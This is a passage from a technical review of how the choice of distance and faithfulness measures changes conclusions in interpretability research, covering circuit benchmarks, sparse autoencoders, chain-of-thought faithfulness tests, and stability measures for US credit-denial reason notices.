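Miller and colleagues concluded that a circuit can't be optimal for a set of prompts alone, because the way researchers disable the rest of the model helps define the task. They demonstrated this with tiny transformers whose algorithm was known in advance. In one, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its activation with the one from another prompt changed nothing, since the positions were the same, but replacing it with zero destroyed information the model needed. The connection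 therefore belongs to the correct circuit when researchers replace activations with zero, but not when they take them from another prompt. Three automatic searches had seemed to fail on these models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once they used the same replacement method as the reference circuit.

### Performing well or matching the model

A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Whether that is a success depends on the purpose of the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, therefore use two scores. Both start from the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers:

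f = (m(circuit) − m(empty))/(m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every part disabled. They calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

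These are some of the results for simple multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG, which scores single neurons | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, which scores connections | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP, a faster version that also scores connections | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The order of the first three methods reverses, but the two columns describe different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues built circuits from the parts with the highest scores, which help the correct answer. For CMD, they used the parts with the largest scores in either direction. The two selection rules must have produced different circuits, because the CMD of any one set of circuits is at least the distance between its CPR and 1. A set with a CPR of 1.87 would have a CMD of at least 0.87, but the reported CMD is 0.33.

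The CPR circuits from NAP-IG are therefore further from the full model than random circuits are. They perform so well because they leave out parts of the model that work against the correct answer. They may be useful for finding which parts support a behavior, but they are a poor description of what the model does.

If f never exceeds 1, the two scores for one set of circuits add up to 1, as they do for the random circuits in the table. Both scores then rank any two methods the same way. The rankings can differ only when circuits outperform the model, or when researchers build different circuits for each score, as they did here.

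EAP-IG-inputs, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points between two prompts, had the best average on both scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well in the benchmark's follow-up competition.

### KL compared with answer agreement

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit with the lower KL also gives the same answers as the full model more often. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would probably do better on both measures. They calculated KL on 100 prompts and answer agreement on another 100. For both measures, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts. On the year-completion task, they counted correct answers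 (any later year) instead of agreement with the full model.

In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automatic search methods, the circuit with the better KL score had the worse score on its answers. Such reversals also occurred when logit difference or probability difference replaced KL. When the researchers made circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones, the share of pairs with reversals was 4.4% to 7.8% on the four tasks with ordinary language models.

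Some of these reversals are probably near-ties. Each circuit gave about 300 answers per task, so one different answer changes its score by 0.33 percentage points. In the comparisons between known circuits and altered versions, the average loss was exactly 0.33 points on two of the tasks. Chance is less likely to explain larger losses, and 333 pairs of altered circuits on the four tasks differed by at least 5 points.

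Geng and colleagues treat answer agreement as the standard and call these cases misrankings. But answer agreement is coarse, since it ignores any change in probability that doesn't flip the answer. Low KL and high answer agreement are different goals, so these cases partly reflect a difference between two reasonable measures.

On some tasks, the choice of replacement activations had a larger effect than the choice of measure could explain. When the task was completing years, replacing activations with zeros raised the share of misranked pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that KL favored gave a correct year 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. Geng and colleagues attribute this to parts inside the circuit behaving differently because they receive unfamiliar inputs. Restoring some of the original activations reversed 96 of 100 misrankings,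 but the researchers had selected those cases, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in general.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Researchers can measure the squared error of the reconstruction, or put it back into the model and measure the KL divergence between the new output and the original. Squared error counts all errors in the activations equally, while KL divergence counts only those that affect the output.

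*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared squared error with KL. For autoencoders that differed only in size, the two measures were linked by a simple power law, so the sizes ranked in the same order under both. Autoencoders that always use a fixed number of features improved on earlier designs under both measures, but by more under KL and a related measure of prediction error. Some later autoencoders train on KL directly, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes these as end-to-end autoencoders.

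The choice of reference can make a poor autoencoder look good. Researchers often compare the increase in a model's prediction error when an autoencoder's output replaces the activations with the increase when zeros replace them. Suppose the error is normally 3.0, rises to 12.0 with zeros, and is 3.5 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder then scores 94% because it avoids 94% of the increase caused by zeros, although an increase from 3.0 to 3.5 is large for a language model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead proposes reporting how much computing power it would take to train a language model with the same prediction error as the model using the autoencoder.

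### Explanations in the model's own words

A model's written explanation has no numerical scores to compare with the change in output, so the counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether the explanation mentions a word that changed the answer. Researchers insert a word into the input at random. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

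In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) identified two problems with this test. An explanation that repeats the whole input would always pass, because it mentions every word. The test also counts a change in probability from 49% to 51% but ignores one from 1% to 49%. Their test uses TVD to measure the effect of each inserted word, then calculates the Pearson correlation between that effect and whether the explanation mentions the word. They chose TVD over KL partly because it gives less weight to changes among very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the answer.

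They used three datasets. ECQA has common-sense questions with five options, e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and ComVE asks which of two sentences violates common sense. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 2 70B, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the flip test | Pearson, TVD | Pearson, JSD | Spearman, TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
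| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.068 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.046 |

ECQA explanations look the most faithful under the flip test and the least faithful under the new test. They often repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

The reversal probably comes from the correlation rather than TVD. The correlation exposes an explanation that mentions everything because it includes words that did not change the answer, which the flip test leaves out. Siegel and colleagues introduced the correlation and TVD together and don't report a correlation based on flips, which would separate the two effects. Replacing TVD with JSD left the order of the datasets unchanged.

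Replacing Pearson correlation with Spearman's rho had a larger effect. ComVE scored below ECQA, and one comparison between models reversed. When the models explained before answering on ComVE, the 70B model scored higher than the 13B model by Pearson correlation (0.238 against 0.201) but lower by Spearman's rho (0.128 against 0.173). Many inserted words in the published examples have a TVD of 0.02 or less, and Spearman's rho gives their order as much weight as the order of words with large effects.

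### Changes to the chain of thought

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers test whether the answer depends on this chain by shortening it, replacing it with dots or inserting a mistake. They often measure only whether the answer changes. *CASE* (2026), for example, replaces the whole chain with filler and reports the share of 500 questions on which the answer changes. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) found that probability-based versions of such tests distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations better than yes-or-no versions did.

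The choice of measure doesn't always affect the conclusion. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four models in eight languages on questions that mostly require knowledge and others that mostly require reasoning. They altered the chain of thought in four ways and measured the fall in the answer's probability, the fall in its log probability, and whether the answer flipped. Each pair of measures had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.67 for all four types of alteration.

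Their main finding was also similar under all three measures. On knowledge questions, models relied more on their written reasoning in languages with less training text. After a one-word mistake in the reasoning, the answer's probability fell noticeably on 4% of the knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. The trend was stronger for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions in 11 of the 12 combinations of measure and alteration, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The exception was answer flips after paraphrasing, where the difference was very small. For one model, Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of question disappeared when the researchers counted only answer flips.

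The measures probably agree so well because the models were confident, with a median probability of 1.00 for the original answer. If every answer starts near 1, both falls depend only on the final probability, so they rank the cases in the same order. An answer can flip only if its final probability is below one half, so flips also largely depend on the final probability.

With less confident models, the fall in probability and the fall in log probability can rank results differently. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is larger than one from 0.2 to 0.1 in probability (0.3 against 0.1) but smaller in log probability (0.41 against 0.69). Resck and colleagues preferred log probability because models were less confident in languages with little training text, so their probabilities could not fall as far.

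The choice of measure can also reverse which of two models appears more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with another model, and its outside standard was how often each model's reasoning openly stated what had influenced the answer. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did so 89.4% of the time, more often than the other model's. Measures based on entropy and gradients also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but a KL-based measure of whether the reasoning was necessary ranked it lower. The tests also intervened differently, since the KL test blocked the model's attention to parts of the text, while the gradient test measured the effect of very small changes. The reversal therefore isn't clear evidence against KL.

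Averaging over the steps of a reasoning chain can also make longer chains look less faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) audits a benchmark that removes one step at a time and averages the absolute changes in the answer's probability. If removing one decisive step lowers the probability by 0.8 and removing any other step has no effect, a two-step chain scores 0.40 and a ten-step chain scores 0.08, although the answer depends on the decisive step equally in both. Reporting the largest change along with the average would make this visible.

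### Judging whether the reasoning mentions an influence

Some tests check whether the chain of thought acknowledges a hint, rather than measuring a change in probability. Researchers add the hint to a question and keep the cases where it influenced the answer. They then need a rule for what counts as acknowledging it.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three rules for judging whether written reasoning is faithful to the same 10,276 cases. A search for explicit mentions classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding language models as judges raised the figure to 82.6%, because they recognized mentions that the search had missed. A separate judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, accepted only mentions that played a real part in the reasoning and classified 69.7% as faithful.

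The last two rules differed most on Qwen3.5-27B, by 30.6 percentage points. For two other models, Sonnet was the more lenient judge. Because the gap varies so much between models, changing the rule can change which of two models looks more faithful. Rates are also hard to compare between studies. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 using a different judge, so a higher rate for a newer model could reflect a more lenient judge instead of more faithful reasoning.

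## How to choose a measure for a given claim

Researchers often take the settings of an explanation test from earlier papers. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) note in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that researchers can't tune these settings objectively, because nobody knows the correct explanation. For distance measures, though, the claim under test narrows the choice. An applicant reading four reasons for a refusal and a developer looking for a faulty data column need different measures, even if both want "stable" explanations.

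A researcher can get from a claim to a measure in eight steps:

1. Write down the claim, who uses the explanation and what they do with it.
2. List the changes that must not count and the changes that must.
3. Discard every measure that conflicts with either list.
4. Set the weight on the top features according to how much of the explanation people read.
5. Calibrate the remaining measures on repeated runs, a null reference and a known large change.
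6. Fix the measure, its settings and the threshold before seeing the results.
7. Report one measure each for score sizes, order and top features, along with the raw scores.
8. Score attacks with measures that they did not optimize.

### Which changes should count

The formulas determine which changes a measure ignores:

| Change to the explanation | Little or no effect on | Can have a large effect on |
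|---|---|---|
| Every score doubles | Cosine similarity, all ranking measures | Euclidean distance |
| A heatmap moves by one pixel | Neighborhood scores, earth mover's distance | Top-k overlap, tau |
| A synonym replaces a word | Measures that give credit for synonyms | Jaccard, RBO |
| Features with near-zero scores swap places | Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance, top-k overlap | Tau, rho, footrule |
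| The top two features swap places | Top-k overlap, tau over a long list | RBO with a small p |
| A large score changes sign | Any measure of absolute values | Cosine similarity of signed scores |

Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim. For example, doubling every score matters only to someone who uses the sizes of the scores.

To test a measure against the two lists, the researcher can make each change by hand to a few real explanations and calculate the distances. A measure passes if every change that must count produces a larger distance than every change that must not. If readers of the heartburn explanation care only about its leading word, swapping the top two words should count for more than reversing the last five. In the earlier comparison, cosine similarity fell further for the swap and Kendall's tau fell further for the reversal, so only cosine similarity passes.

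If no measure passes, the researcher can change what goes into the comparison, for example by grouping related columns or rounding scores that are close to zero.

### Weighting and calibration

If every reader looks at exactly four features, a measure that compares only the top four fits. If readers go down the list and stop at different points, rank-biased overlap (RBO) fits better, and setting its parameter p to 0.75 puts about 86% of the weight on the first four places. If a program uses every score, there is no reason to give the top features extra weight.

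Three reference values give the chosen distance a scale. The first is the distance between explanations from repeated runs on the same input, when nothing relevant has changed. The second is the distance expected by chance, such as between pairs of random rankings. The third is the distance after a known large change, such as retraining the model to rely on a different feature.

Suppose the average distance is 0.05 for repeated runs, 0.60 for the retrained model and 0.80 for random rankings. A distance of 0.10 is then slightly more than ordinary variation and far less than the change from retraining. If repeated runs differed by 0.55, the measure could hardly separate ordinary variation from retraining at any threshold, though more samples might help. A catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, a German AI research center, describes adjusting a method's settings step by step until its explanations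 converge.

An attack needs to be scored with a different measure from the one that guides its search, because the search can exploit weaknesses in the guiding measure. This happened when center of mass guided the search for word replacements.

### Credit-denial notices

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation, and several points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* bear on the choice of measure:

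- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the notice may not leave out a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful".
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough.
- Lenders may use various methods to select the reasons.

The law also has purposes beyond accuracy. Its legislative history, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, describes the notices as a way to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

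A lender might claim that its notices are stable, meaning that a second run of the explanation program would give an applicant the same reasons. The measure for this claim must count a new reason as a change. It must ignore the order of the reasons in the notice, because Regulation B doesn't require any order, and it must also ignore the order of the factors that the notice leaves out.

The lender should also compare the factors named in the applicant's notice rather than raw data columns. If several columns measure credit history, swapping one for another doesn't change the notice. The ranking should include only factors that counted against the applicant. Hwang and colleagues ranked features by absolute value, so their top-three sets can include a feature that helped.

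Tau over all the factors is a poor fit for this claim. The table shows four ways two runs could differ when there are 16 factors and the notice lists the top four.

| Difference between the runs | Effect on the notice | Tau, all 16 factors | Top-4 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last twelve factors reverse their order | None | −0.10 | 1 |
| The first four factors reverse their order | None, apart from the order | 0.90 | 1 |
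| The fourth and fifth factors swap places | One new reason | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Factors 5 to 8 move above the first four | Four new reasons | 0.73 | 0 |

The two runs with the lowest Kendall's tau produce the same notice. Two runs that produce completely different notices still have a tau of 0.73, because only 16 of the 120 pairs of factors change order.

The Jaccard index is less suitable when order matters, as it does for another US disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* entitles people who request their credit score to a list of up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance. (The number of credit inquiries can be an extra factor.) Reversing a list of four key factors leaves the Jaccard index at 1 but lowers average overlap from 1 to 0.42.

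A simple baseline is the overlap between notices whose reasons are picked at random. Two random sets of four reasons share one reason on average if there are 16 factors to choose from, and two if there are eight. The rule against leaving out a principal reason supports a strict threshold, where any change of reason counts as a failure.

Top-4 Jaccard misses three things that matter to a lender or regulator:

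- **Near-ties.** If the fourth and fifth factors have almost equal scores, a tiny difference changes the notice. The lender could average many runs before selecting the reasons, and should report how often such ties occur.
- **Factors just below the cut-off.** A protected characteristic in fifth place doesn't affect the index, although it matters for detecting discrimination.
- **Accuracy.** Every run could name the same wrong reasons, so the lender needs a separate test of faithfulness.

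The official interpretation also contains a similarity test. It gives two example methods, one that finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, and another that uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but the CFPB doesn't define this phrase. The number of shared reasons is a natural measure for an unordered list, but the text gives no basis for deciding how many must match.

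### What the law leaves open

Faithfulness is harder to settle than stability because it depends on what "principal reason" means. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting reasons. The method takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among the factors using a version of the Shapley value. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons.

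A reference profile close to the approval line fits both the law and the purpose of the notice. The notice explains why the lender refused the application, and the applicant needs to know what fell short of the standard for approval. The first of the CFPB's two examples also uses applicants who barely passed. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated it with a strong applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every feature.

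They give less guidance about factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4 together but have no effect alone. Delinquency and inquiries independently raise the log-odds by 3 and 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
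| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries if the lender used Shapley shares, and the other two factors if it used the effect of a single correction. The Jaccard index between these two notices is 0, but it would be 1 if each notice listed all four factors. An applicant who received the Shapley notice would have no reason to check their utilization figure, even if it was wrong.

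Correcting one factor at a time also fails in some cases. If two factors are both bad and either one is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor is credited with causing it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat interactions. A distance measure can show that two notices differ, but not which kind of reason the law should require.

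Amendments to Regulation B that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports a lawsuit against the changes. Shanklin and colleagues say the amendments left the notice requirements in place.

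State law may change how much applicants read. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A list of data doesn't rank the reasons for a denial, but an applicant who sees all of it may ask about a factor that the explanation ranks tenth. A stability test limited to the top four factors would then cover too little.

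### Finding a faulty feature

A developer debugging a model may care most about a feature in the tail of the ranking. Suppose a loan model has 40 columns, including a branch code that someone left in by mistake. In a new version of the model, the code rises from last place to twelfth in an applicant's explanation, and the other columns keep their order.

| Measure | Similarity between the two explanations |
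|---|---|
| Top-4 Jaccard | 1 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | Over 0.999 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Tau | 0.93 |

The change barely affects the head-weighted measures, and it has little effect on tau because one column is involved in only a small share of the pairs. The developer needs a measure for each column. Hwang and colleagues propose feature-wise sensitivity, the average absolute difference in one feature's score between runs. The developer can apply the same idea to the two versions of the model. If the branch code's score rises from 0.001 to 0.020 and normally varies by 0.001 between runs, the change is obvious.

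Averaging over applicants can also hide a rare problem. If the code affects 1% of applicants and their explanations change completely, with a distance of 1, the average distance is only about 0.01. The developer should look at the largest changes as well as the average. But testing many columns produces false alarms. If each of 40 columns has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold when nothing has changed, two will exceed it on average.

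A planted error serves as the known large change for calibration. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who add a known shortcut to the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether an explanation method ranks it near the top. To prepare for rare errors, the developer should plant a rare shortcut, because success with a common one would show little about rare cases.

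### Reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist of what studies that use attributions should report. The items include whether the researchers took absolute values or rescaled the scores, how many samples and which random seeds they used, and the results of at least one faithfulness measure and one stability measure.

The credit model example shows why a checklist needs more detail about measures. It reports an infidelity of 0.012 but no chance level, so a reader can't tell whether that is good. It also gives no stability result, although stability is on the checklist. Its SHAP values are calculated exactly, so they have no sampling error, but the explanation could still change with small differences in an applicant's data.

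A fuller report would state the claim, the changes that should and should not count, the measure's settings (including k or p and the treatment of ties), and the source of the threshold. It would also give results for all three kinds of measure. Researchers would judge the claim by the measure they fixed in advance and use the others to help explain the result, for example by identifying near-ties. Including the raw scores would let other researchers try more measures without rerunning the explanation method.

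### Does a choice of measures invite selective reporting?

A researcher with many acceptable measures could report only the most flattering result. Wickstrøm and colleagues demonstrated this danger with a deletion test for heatmaps. They varied how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to normalize the scores, which gave 18 combinations. On handwritten digits, changing the replacement from random noise to blurring was enough to reverse the order of two methods (lower is better):

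| Method | Noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |

On a set of medical images, each of the three methods came first under some combination.

Fixing the test in advance prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on the test. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) therefore recommends multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues similarly average each method's rank over all the combinations. On their scale, where lower is better, layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41. The gap of 0.02 between the first two is very small compared with the standard deviation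 of Kernel SHAP's ranks, which was 0.31.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a multiverse with too many or poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects, which is a good reason to discard unsuitable measures first. If nine of ten measures give most of their weight to the tail, an average over all ten is little use for judging a four-reason notice. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) supports such filtering. It reexamined three well-known social science analyses, keeping only the choices that fit stated causal assumptions. One finding still looked fragile, the second's instability turned out to come from unjustified choices, and the verdict that the third was fragile was reversed.

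Testing a claim under several measures is easier than it was. Comparing saved explanations under another measure takes little computing, and AI agents can now run whole multiverse analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents re-examined ten published studies and found that some conclusions became stronger, some were hard to sustain, and others depended on particular choices, including choices of measurement. But *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that explicit encouragement in the prompt could substantially steer agents' conclusions, and it recommends publishing the prompts along with the code.

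### When the requirements conflict

The list of changes to ignore can contradict the list of changes to count. A lender may want to ignore differences smaller than the normal variation between runs but count every new reason in a notice. Suppose the notice lists the top four factors, and the fourth and fifth score 0.102 and 0.101. If they swap places, the difference in scores is negligible but the notice contains a new reason, so no measure can satisfy both requirements.

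The researcher then has to decide which requirement takes priority, preferably before seeing the results. For credit notices, the rule against omitting a principal reason is a strong argument for counting the swap. The lender could avoid some of these conflicts without changing the measure by naming both factors in the notice when they are nearly tied, since the law sets no fixed number of reasons.

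### What people notice

The procedure depends on knowing what users need, which researchers seldom measure. Their best evidence about similarity comes from images. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) asked people to guess which of two labels an image classifier had chosen for each of 89 images. One group of 46 saw a heatmap with each image, and another group of 41 did not. Other participants marked the regions they expected to matter for each label.

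Yang and colleagues then predicted the first group's guesses from how similar the heatmaps were to the marked regions. The average squared error was 0.005 lower with cosine similarity than with the sum of absolute differences (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.010). This advantage is modest, about a third of the 0.014 improvement over ignoring the heatmap. They compared only these two measures, so their results can't show whether a top-k or neighborhood score would have done better.

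*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that people were more willing to accept a heatmap that extended beyond an object than one that covered only part of it. The Jaccard index can be the same for both errors. For an object of 100 pixels, it is 0.67 both for a heatmap that covers the whole object plus 50 other pixels and for one that covers only 67 pixels of the object. However, the study was about how well heatmaps matched objects, which concerns plausibility rather than the similarity of two explanations.

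*Structure-measure* (2017) offers a more useful design, although it tested maps of objects instead of explanations. The researchers selected 100 pairs of maps that two measures had ranked differently, and asked people which map in each pair looked more like the correct one. Pairs on which the measures agree can't show which measure is better, so leaving them out saves participants' time.

The same design would suit credit notices, though no study appears to have used it for them. Researchers could find pairs of notices that tau and top-4 Jaccard rank differently, show them to people recently refused credit, and ask what they would check or change after reading each one.
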